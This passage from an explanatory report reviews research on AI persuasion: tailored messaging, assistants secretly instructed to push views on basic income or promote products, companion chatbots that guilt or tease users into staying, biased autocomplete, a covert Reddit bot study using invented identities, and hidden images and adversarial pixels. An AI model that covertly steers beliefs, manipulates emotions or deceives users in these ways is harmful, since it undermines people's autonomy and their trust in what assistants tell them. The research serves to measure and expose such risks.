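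Low stakes probably made participants easier to influence. Someone spending $500 of their own money would have more reason to compare products elsewhere. Salvi and colleagues had also asked participants not to look up the books on the web, which removed one of the simplest defences against a slanted recommendation. But random sponsorship may have made persuasion harder, because the model often had to promote a book that was not the best match. A real advertiser could choose to promote a product only to people likely to want it.

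The objectives in these experiments also came from explicit instructions, which the models followed consistently. An objective that arose by accident in training might affect answers less regularly. It could then have a smaller effect on each choice and be harder to find.

Each participant had a single session, which lasted about eleven minutes in the book experiment and about an hour in the farming experiment. A person who uses the same assistant for months may come to trust it more and check its advice less. But they also have more chances to notice that one brand of vitamins keeps appearing in answers about meetings, sleep and holiday packing.

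## How much tailoring to a person's traits and moods adds

An assistant can steer people without knowing anything about them, as the coding agent in the farming experiment did. A user profile helps a persuader only if messages based on it work better than one good message sent to everyone.

Suppose half the people who ask how to stay alert in meetings care most about energy, and the other half care most about saving money. The assistant can recommend the vitamin tablets with message 1, which stresses energy, or message 2, which stresses the low price. The table shows how much each message raises people's interest in buying, in points on a 100-point scale.

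| | People who want energy | People who want to save | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Message 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If everyone gets the same message, the average effect is 4 points, whichever message it is. If each person gets the one that works better on them, the average is (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5. The gain from tailoring is the difference, 1.5 points. In general:

Gain = E[maxₘ eₘ(i)] − maxₘ E[eₘ(i)]

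Here eₘ(i) is the effect of message m on person i, and E is the average over all people. The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them, and the second is the average effect when everyone gets the single message that works best on average.

In practice, the assistant has to guess which kind of person it is talking to. If it guesses right 70% of the time, the other 30% of people get the message that works less well on them, and the average effect on them is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 points. The overall effect is 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 4.6 points. Tailoring therefore gains 0.6 points instead of 1.5, and at 50% accuracy it would gain nothing.

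A strong general message can also remove the gain from tailoring. Suppose a third message, which cites a doctor's recommendation, moves both groups by 5 points. Sending it to everyone would then work better than tailoring with 70% accuracy.

### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Experiments on tailoring disagree partly because they compare tailored messages with different things. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had early OpenAI models write ads for particular personalities, such as one iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted participants were, the more they preferred the first ad. The researchers found similar effects for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the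 ads made no significant difference. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about pop-up warnings on political ads, so tailoring may work even when people know about it.

Matz and colleagues mostly compared an ad for the participant's own personality with an ad for a different one. In the tablet example, that difference is 5.5 − 2.5 = 3 points, twice the real gain from tailoring. Their main measure was how persuasive people found an ad. When each participant saw only one ad per topic, a match raised this rating but had no significant effect on what people would pay or donate. A final study compared personalised ads with generic ones, and they count it as further evidence for personalisation. However, each participant's generic ad was picked at random from five that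 ChatGPT had written from a one-line prompt, and a better generic ad might have narrowed the gap.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals matched to the recipient with generic appeals and with mismatched ones, which were tailored to the wrong kind of person. The mismatched appeals consistently did worst. The matched appeals raised more than the generic ones in one study but not in the other. A large gap between matched and mismatched messages may therefore exist mainly because a bad match makes a message less effective.

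*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no advantage for tailored messages over generic ones. GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues, using up to nine facts about each reader. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points on average, generic ones by 6.2 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The difference between tailored and generic messages was not statistically significant overall, but on sanctions against China the generic message was clearly better, moving opinion by 11.9 points compared with 7.3. Messages based on more facts were not significantly more persuasive.

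One explanation Hackenburg and Margetts offer is that GPT-4 poorly represented what particular groups believe, or treated everyone in a group alike. A better model might tailor messages more effectively, and in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they agree that their result does not rule out effective tailoring by AI.

A study by Ben Tappin and colleagues came closest to the comparison in the formula. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, one group of participants received the message that had done best in earlier tests, while another received messages chosen by age, gender and party. Tailored messages did better on immigration, but Hackenburg and Margetts describe that advantage as specific to the issue. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting by one attribute worked as well as targeting by several.

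Products may offer more scope for tailoring than political opinions, but the results for products are also uneven. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three experiments with 618 people, in which matching messages to personality had inconsistent effects unless the messages stayed close to the main features of the product or action. A company can also use a profile to decide what to promote to whom, and experiments with an assigned political position cannot measure the effect of that choice. In the e-book study, participants chose sponsored books more often when the model linked those books to their tastes, although this was only a correlation.

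### Tailoring in a conversation

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the e-book study. In the experiment, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a person without it.

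This figure combines the effect of debating GPT-4 with the effect of the data. GPT-4 without the data also did somewhat better than people, though not significantly. The data raised its odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a margin of error from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the effect could be large or absent. The original article called this difference significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still attributed the whole 81.2% to personalisation.

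Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured this more precisely in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on political issues. A conversation with a model simply instructed to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by about 8.3 percentage points. The table shows how much several changes added to that effect.

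| Change | Extra effect, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Personalising the model's replies with data about the participant | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Generating at least 12 replies and sending the one predicted to persuade most | 2.32 |

The last figure is for two freely downloadable models. For commercial models, the same method added only about 0.6 points. Personalisation never added more than one point, whether the researchers put participants' data in the prompt or used it in training. The data included participants' own explanations of their views, so crude demographic profiles alone don't explain the small gain.

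However, the models without a profile could read what participants wrote during the conversation and respond to their objections. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation, and the total effect of adapting to a person could be larger. The method of choosing among replies also took into account the earlier parts of the conversation, so some of its effect may come from tailoring.

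Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), which presents a research framework by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, gives a more optimistic view of tailoring. It reports that research generally finds better results for individualised messages, and that most studies have targeted only one personality trait. Models that combine many traits might do better, but people might also find the resulting messages intrusive. Experiments comparing tailored messages with strong generic ones mostly point to a small gain, which could still be profitable across millions of users.

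### Persuading without asking

An assistant without a profile of the user can still ask questions. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, would ask them. Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what others know and want. Planning with it means finding these things out and choosing what to say accordingly.

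In their game, a persuader tries to make a target choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the proposals' effects, while the target knows only some. In the revealed version, the persuader can also see what the target knows and wants. In the hidden version, it has to ask or guess.

The first target was a program that changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. If the persuader told it everything, it chose a proposal the persuader did not want, so the persuader had to choose which facts to reveal. Later targets were people, first with preferences that the researchers assigned and then with their own. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

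| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | Human persuader, hidden | Human persuader, revealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

With the program, o3 did no better than chance in the hidden version, but it did persuade people. In the hidden games with people who had their own preferences, it asked an average of only 0.6 questions about what they knew or wanted, and disclosed 5.1 facts. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade by other means, such as rhetoric or the quantity of information it gives. People may also have volunteered what they wanted, making questions less necessary.

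The rise from 43% to 94% suggests that some profiles could matter far more than those in the political experiments. In the revealed games, o3 received people's answers to survey questions about the things the proposals would affect. An assistant with memory may hold similarly relevant information, such as the woman's account of why she needs to stay alert. But the two figures come from only 23 and 18 games, and the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. More recent models may also ask more questions than o3 did.

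### Emotional appeals when a user says goodbye

A persuader can also exploit feelings by choosing the right moment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 short conversations on six apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to a goodbye were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some of these replies suggested the user was leaving too soon, some implied the chatbot would suffer, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

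The researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. After a neutral reply, participants stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot instead said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After a reply meant to make them feel guilty ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), they stayed for 42 seconds.

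Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing. Anger helped explain why they sent more messages after each of the manipulative replies, but guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the participants repeated that they were leaving, and many were being polite, so the extra time doesn't mean they had changed their minds.

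In another experiment, people who read the guilt-inducing reply were more inclined to stop using such an app than people who read a neutral one. The reply that aroused curiosity did not have this effect. A company that wanted to keep its users would therefore have good reason to prefer curiosity, which also kept people on the app longest.

None of this required the chatbot to infer a mood, because the goodbye triggered the reply and everyone in the same experimental group got the same words. The audit also used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the apps had little opportunity to learn about the user. De Freitas and colleagues show that emotional pressure can delay people's departure, but they don't show that inferring people's feelings first makes it more effective.

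### Adapting to signs of emotion

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. In the study, 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received these measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

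Before the researchers told participants about the sensing, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across all conversations, before and after this disclosure, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 adaptive conversations and 12 of 46 ordinary ones.

The result does not show that the model inferred emotions correctly, because Wei and colleagues did not test its inferences. A fast heartbeat can mean anger, interest or discomfort from wearing a headset. The ordinary chatbot also lacked the instructions to infer and adapt, so the measurements may not have caused the difference. The adaptive chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might have been more persuasive regardless of what the participant felt.

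There is therefore no direct evidence on one of the most worrying uses of a profile, in which an assistant correctly infers from ordinary messages that someone is anxious or lonely and uses that feeling to sell them something. Researchers could test this by giving every model the same instructions but fitting some replies to the user's own inferred mood and others to a stranger's. If both kinds persuaded equally well, inferring the user's mood would have added nothing. The experiment would be hard to run ethically because researchers have reason to exclude the people most at risk, as Sabour and colleagues did in their study of misleading advisers.

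## Hidden influence on beliefs over many conversations

The experiments on covert persuasion described so far each took a single session, on a task the researchers had set. An assistant in daily use has months to influence people, but most of their questions have nothing to do with the belief it is trying to change. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion under those conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

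The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice input and a phone app, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After at least four weeks of ordinary use, 3,160 people entered the experiment, which concerned universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The researchers expected many Americans to have no firm opinion on UBI, and the subject fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and automation.

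| Group | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view of UBI when an opening arose | About autumn |
| One open conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Argued against the user's view of UBI |

In the covert group, the system prompt contained an extra passage headed "Private confidential goals". It instructed the model to argue for UBI with opponents and against it with supporters. The model was to add one or two sentences about UBI at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on a related subject. The researchers paid people in all three groups to have at least ten conversations a week.

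In the final survey, participants answered three questions about UBI just before and just after the chat. The first set of answers measures the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, and the second measures the effect of the open conversation.

Covert persuasion moved attitudes towards the assistant's side by 0.05 points on the survey's five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), and the open conversation moved them by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote, counting neutral answers as "no". Covert persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by 21.

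The 1-point figure has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so this question alone does not show that covert persuasion changed any votes. The 0.034 figure narrowly passed the researchers' preregistered test for statistical significance. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no clear sign of one building up.

### Why the covert effect was so small

The assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks just a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention.

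Rarity explains only part of the result, however. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on the people whom the covert arguments reached by dividing the effect on the whole group by the share reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The 0.51 is the increase in the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone else. If covert persuasion had a smaller effect only because the assistant rarely argued its side, the result would be close to 0.36. The tenfold difference between open and covert persuasion therefore has two causes. About half of the covert group received no argument, which accounts for a factor of two, and the arguments had only about a fifth of the effect of open persuasion on the people who did receive them.

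Having slightly more persuasive conversations did not move participants' attitudes further either. The researchers replayed participants' earlier conversations under the hidden instruction to predict how many openings each person would give the assistant. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The groups differed by only about one conversation, so this comparison can't show what twenty would do.

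Concealment also limits how much an assistant can say. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. An assistant helping someone plan a household budget can't add four paragraphs on welfare policy without making its persuasion obvious.

This restriction removes much of what makes chatbots persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of open persuasion, models changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, largely because they supplied more information faster. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, experts could match it after coaching.

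Inattention is another plausible reason. Someone who wants to know whether they can afford a car may skim past a remark about UBI. Velez and colleagues did not test whether participants read or remembered such remarks. Their data can distinguish rarity from the other explanations, but not the amount of argument from inattention, because the covert remarks were both shorter than the open arguments and irrelevant to the conversation.

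Forgetting may have contributed too. Participants gave their views minutes after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a covert remark. Among people whose conversations had given the assistant an opportunity to make a covert remark in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. This higher figure is only weak evidence of forgetting, because people's choice of topics determined whether they were in this group.

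An earlier test on the same platform suggests that hiding the aim does not in itself make persuasion weak. The researchers randomly gave the assistant a secret instruction, either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to present both sides, and paid participants to discuss social media with it. The one-sided instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the UBI effect. The shift was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared by the end of September, about nine weeks after the instruction ended. The UBI experiment had a different subject and comparison group, so the effect sizes are not strictly comparable. Still, covert persuasion probably works much better on people who are already thinking about the subject.

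Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). During the eight weeks, they used and trusted it about as much as the others did. All participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

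### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People who write about a subject are already thinking about it, so a writing assistant can influence their views right away. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant, based on the early model GPT-3, that suggested text favouring one side. Their posts and their answers in a survey afterwards moved towards that side. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

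Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2023 study, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026 (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. One group received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests. Another read the same arguments as a list before writing, which shows how much the arguments alone could influence opinion.

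On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none, but their views also shifted.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about one of four issues, including the death penalty and fracking. Their views again moved towards the assistant's side, and neither warning people about its bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the people who received suggestions considered them "reasonable and balanced".

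The open conversation about UBI had an effect of roughly half a point. The comparison is loose because the questions differed, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects.

### How co-writing differs from hearing an argument

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied why suggestions have this effect. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and analysed the records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

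A writer normally starts by searching their memory for something to say. Autocomplete interrupts this search by showing a suggestion after a pause of about two seconds, when the writer is most likely to be thinking. The writer then considers whether they agree with the suggestion instead of asking what they think. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

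Writers readily agreed with the assistant's suggestions. One participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Writers then added examples from their own lives, which made the borrowed ideas feel personal. Suggestions sometimes influenced writers even when they rejected them. Two participants felt provoked to argue against the suggestions they saw, so the suggestions still determined what they wrote about.

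Influence is harder to notice when writing with an assistant than when hearing an argument, because a listener knows that somebody else is making the argument and can look for its weak points. People who write with an assistant finish with a text in their own name and feel in control because they could have deleted any sentence, but they never see the ideas that the assistant didn't suggest. In the 2023 sessions, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people without an assistant, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections.

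It is less clear how a biased text changes its writer's opinion. According to Dolan, Williams-Ceci mentions three possibilities. People may adjust their views to fit what they have written, infer their views from the text, or find the suggested points easier to recall. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these.

Like most survey experiments, the writing studies are limited because researchers chose the subject and made sure people engaged with it. Hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft and refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), but much of that text is presumably routine email. The assistants in the studies were also deliberately biased, and ordinary ones may influence people differently. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy reliance on a model raised the share of essays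 that took a neutral position by 69%.

### The dispute over effects outside the laboratory

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Most experiments guarantee that participants receive the message and measure whether they accept it. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is the hard part, and that this will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

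In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in politics and found hardly any. In the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its text-message chatbots. Republican groups paid for about 90% of AI-generated ads by spending, yet Democrats beat the polls by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

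This evidence is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. So many things influence an election that its result can't reveal a one-point shift, and a successful covert campaign might never be reported. Tadepalli's examples also mostly involve strangers competing for attention, whereas the owner of a popular assistant already has its users' attention.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) gives reasons to think laboratory tests understate what models can do. Researchers rarely try everything a ruthless persuader would, partly because it would be unethical. An exception was a much-criticised study in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The accounts invented identities, including that of a rape victim, and changed more minds than 98% of human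 users. However, people go to this forum to have their opinions challenged, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional in overall persuasive ability.

Laboratory results also vary in size. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instruction to persuade. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), ordinary chats had no significant effect on people's opinions, but the model moved 1.2 points towards theirs on the rating scale. An assistant without a hidden objective may therefore confirm its users' beliefs more than it changes them.

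The UBI experiment supports the sceptics more directly than election results do. Its participants already used the assistant regularly and trusted it moderately, so it had their attention, but rarely on the relevant subject. However, Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instruction restrained, and they neither trained the model to persuade nor gave it biased sources. A company that did both might have more influence, but at a greater risk of being noticed.

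### Small shifts across many people

A shift too small to matter to any one person can still change the result of a close vote. Suppose 4 million voters in a state use the same assistant, and half of them oppose a ballot measure. If covert persuasion switched 1% of those opponents, 20,000 people would change sides and the margin would shift by 40,000 votes. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete studies, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election.

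One company can also exert this influence cheaply and in a single direction. Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. A company that owns an assistant already reaches its users, and can change the assistant's instructions for all of them at once. The influence of thousands of writers or canvassers with different opinions would partly cancel out.

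The 1% in this example comes from the uncertain estimate for UBI, a topic the researchers chose because opinions on it should be easy to change. They expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections. Assistants may also have fewer opportunities to influence users than in the experiment. The researchers cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, which found that about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Companies with rival assistants might push users in opposite directions.

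A writing assistant can influence people who never use it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares human-written texts with versions produced by language models. In one set of texts about abortion, 17% of those opposing abortion were classified as favourable in the model's version, while only 2% changed in the other direction. Some of these changes may be classifier errors. But if a widely used assistant altered posts this way, readers would get a false impression of what other people believe, even if none of the writers had changed their minds.

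## Images, sounds and text below conscious awareness

Anyone could read the covert remarks about basic income on the screen; only their purpose was hidden. A strictly subliminal message cannot be consciously perceived. But people can also miss the influence of something they do perceive. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* describes an experiment in which a British supermarket played French accordion music on some days and German brass bands on others. Shoppers more often chose wine from the country whose music was playing, but very few could say afterwards whether they had heard any music. The music was not subliminal, because it was loud enough to hear.

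In "subliminal learning", a trait passes from one model to another through training data, without involving human perception. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that a model fine-tuned on number sequences from another model that was told to love cats sometimes starts to favour cats too.

### James Vicary's cinema experiment

In September 1957, the market researcher James Vicary told a press conference that he had flashed the slogans "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in New Jersey. Each flash supposedly lasted three milliseconds and came every five seconds during the film. He claimed that popcorn sales had risen by 58% and soda sales by 18%. Other researchers failed to reproduce the result, and in 1962 Vicary admitted that the experiment was "a gimmick". By then, Britain and Australia had banned subliminal advertising.

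Real experiments over the following decades found very little effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) combined 23 results from nine articles and found an average correlation of 0.06 between seeing a hidden message and choosing the product. If about half of shoppers pick a product, that correlation means roughly 53% of those who saw the message pick it, compared with 47% of those who didn't. Only three of the 23 results were statistically significant in favour of subliminal advertising. Trappey could not include Vicary's experiment because it had no usable statistics.

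### Flashed brand names and existing needs

Interest revived in 2001, when Dutch researchers flashed the words "cola" and "drink" at students during an attention test. The students became more likely to ask for a drink, but not for cola in particular. One possible reason is that Coca-Cola already comes to mind so easily that a flash can't speed this up.

Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, therefore used Lipton Ice, an iced tea that quenches thirst but is few people's first choice. They flashed its name 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each, while some participants did a visual detection task. Others saw a meaningless string of letters instead. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and mineral water. In a second experiment, the researchers first gave half the participants something salty to make them thirsty. The table shows the share who chose Lipton Ice, as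 reported in a Scientific American article by one of the researchers.

| | Saw "Lipton Ice" | Saw meaningless letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thirsty | More than 80% | 30% |
| Not thirsty | About 50% | 20% |

Karremans and colleagues concluded that the flashes worked only on thirsty people. The 30-point gap among the others was presumably not statistically significant, which suggests that the groups were small and the percentages imprecise. In a later experiment, some of the same researchers found an effect only in thirsty people who liked Lipton Ice but didn't drink it regularly. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna had reported earlier, in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, that words about thirst made an advertisement more persuasive only to people who were already thirsty. On this evidence, a flash can at most make one way of satisfying an existing desire come to mind sooner.

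One weakness of the Lipton experiment is that 23 milliseconds is long enough for some people to recognise a word. Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, addressed this by flashing a logo for 10 milliseconds during a computer game and immediately covering it with a jumbled image. The logo belonged to one of two invented brands of dextrose pills, and 64 students could eat pills of either brand between rounds. The more tired they were, the more they favoured the brand whose logo had been flashed. Afterwards, each student watched 50 more flashes and tried to say which logo had appeared. On average they did no better than chance, and leaving out the few who did better did not change the result.

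Other attempts have been less successful. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found that flashing a brand name influenced thirsty people's choices in a simulated shop, but not when they chose 15 minutes later. Huestegge, in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, reports some signs of an effect in a first experiment with 230 people and none in a second with 146, although the researchers had made everyone in the second as thirsty as possible. *How not to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024) argues that many older experiments, including some by its own authors, never properly established that participants had failed to see the hidden stimulus. The effect may still be real, but it has mostly appeared in small studies and may not last long enough to influence a later purchase.

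A warning may be enough to stop subliminal advertising from influencing people. Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues tested this in 2013. Based on their results, the British Psychological Society suggests that people may be fairly safe from it when they are being cautious, for example before an expensive purchase. But warnings did not reduce the influence of the biased writing assistants, whose suggestions people could read.

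An AI assistant would have more information than a cinema owner about whom to target. The woman with the sick note has told her assistant that mornings are bad, so it could in principle flash the brand of vitamin tablets when she is tired. But a language model produces text and has no control over how many milliseconds a word stays on the screen. The operator would have to build the flashes into the app, and the screen would have to refresh fast enough to show them. Bermeitinger and colleagues used monitors that refreshed 100 times a second, so each 10-millisecond flash lasted a single refresh. A generated video with 24 frames a second cannot show anything for less than about 42 milliseconds, which is long enough for many viewers to notice. In the 2000 US presidential election, a Republican advertisement showed the letters "rats" about 30 milliseconds before the rest of the word "bureaucrats",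 and television stations soon withdrew it.

### Words and shapes hidden in images

A still image can hide a message in its pattern of light and dark. A generator such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits a written description. An additional network called ControlNet makes the picture fit a second image as well, such as a word in black letters on white. If the description asks for a mountain village, the generator can fit both the description and the word by putting dark roofs and shadows where the letters are and snow everywhere else. A viewer sees a village up close, but the houses blur together and the word appears when the picture is viewed from across the room or shrunk to a thumbnail.

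A setting called the weight determines how closely the scene follows the hidden pattern. *SemVink* (2025), which tested whether AI models could recognise such hidden content, used weights between 1.2 and 1.4. People could not see the word below 1.2, and the scene began to look unnatural above 1.4.

People have used this technique to spread propaganda. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) describes pictures circulating online with hidden antisemitic and neo-Nazi symbols or racist slogans. When its researchers generated similar images, human reviewers found the hateful message in 84.5% of them. However, people who make such pictures want at least some viewers to find the message, and most people can see it once someone points it out.

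An image would be strictly subliminal only if the weight were set too low for people to see the hidden word. The studies of hidden content test whether people and software can recognise it, not whether it changes what anyone thinks or buys. The experiments with brand names can't settle this either, because they flashed the names for 10 milliseconds and a picture stays in view far longer.

### Pixel changes designed to fool machines

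Some alterations to an image have a large effect on software and hardly any on people. An image classifier is a program that assigns probabilities to what a picture might show. An attacker who wants it to mistake an omelette for a cat can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of "cat" and nudge them all in the right direction. Formally, the attacker looks for the alteration δ that solves:

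maximise P(A | x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original picture, A is the false answer, and δᵢ is the change to one colour value of one pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255. The limit ε keeps each change small, so a person sees an omelette with, at most, a little noise.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such changes also affect people. In three of their experiments, each with about 390 participants, people looked at two nearly identical versions of a picture for as long as they liked and picked the one that was more like a named object, such as a cat or a bottle.

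In the most convincing of these experiments, the researchers altered one copy of a picture to make classifiers see a cat and the other to make them see a truck. Participants sometimes had to say which copy was more cat-like and sometimes which was more truck-like, even if the picture showed neither. They tended to give different answers to the two questions, so they were not just choosing the sharper or less noisy copy. At the weakest alteration (ε = 2), they picked the copy altered towards the category they were asked about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to make the alterations picked it 85.3% of the time. Larger alterations had a larger effect on people, and the average across all four strengths, from 2 to 16, was about 56%.

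The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it depended on an unusual task. When people must choose between two copies of a picture of an omelette and there is no correct answer, even a faint resemblance to a cat can decide their choice. Participants made few mistakes when they saw one altered picture and had to say what it showed. Someone looking at a single product photo also has no second copy to compare it with.

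Other researchers doubt that people and machines respond to the same features at all. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined earlier experiments with images that fool classifiers, many of which looked stranger than those of Veerabadran and colleagues. People's agreement with the machines fell almost to chance when the study controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the answers people could choose from. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 60 people judged 1,008 images that researchers had tuned to make classifiers favor opposing answers. The participants largely agreed with one another, but none of the four classifiers predicted their choices much better than chance. Changing pixels until a classifier gives the desired answer is therefore an unreliable way to change what people see.

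Veerabadran and colleagues still consider the risk worth studying, because a computer can produce such images automatically and a weak effect on each person can add up across a population. They did not test whether altered pixels can make a politician look more trustworthy, which would matter more than making an image look slightly like a cat. Ordinary text, such as the chatbots used in the e-book experiment, would probably be far more persuasive.

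### Speech hidden in sound

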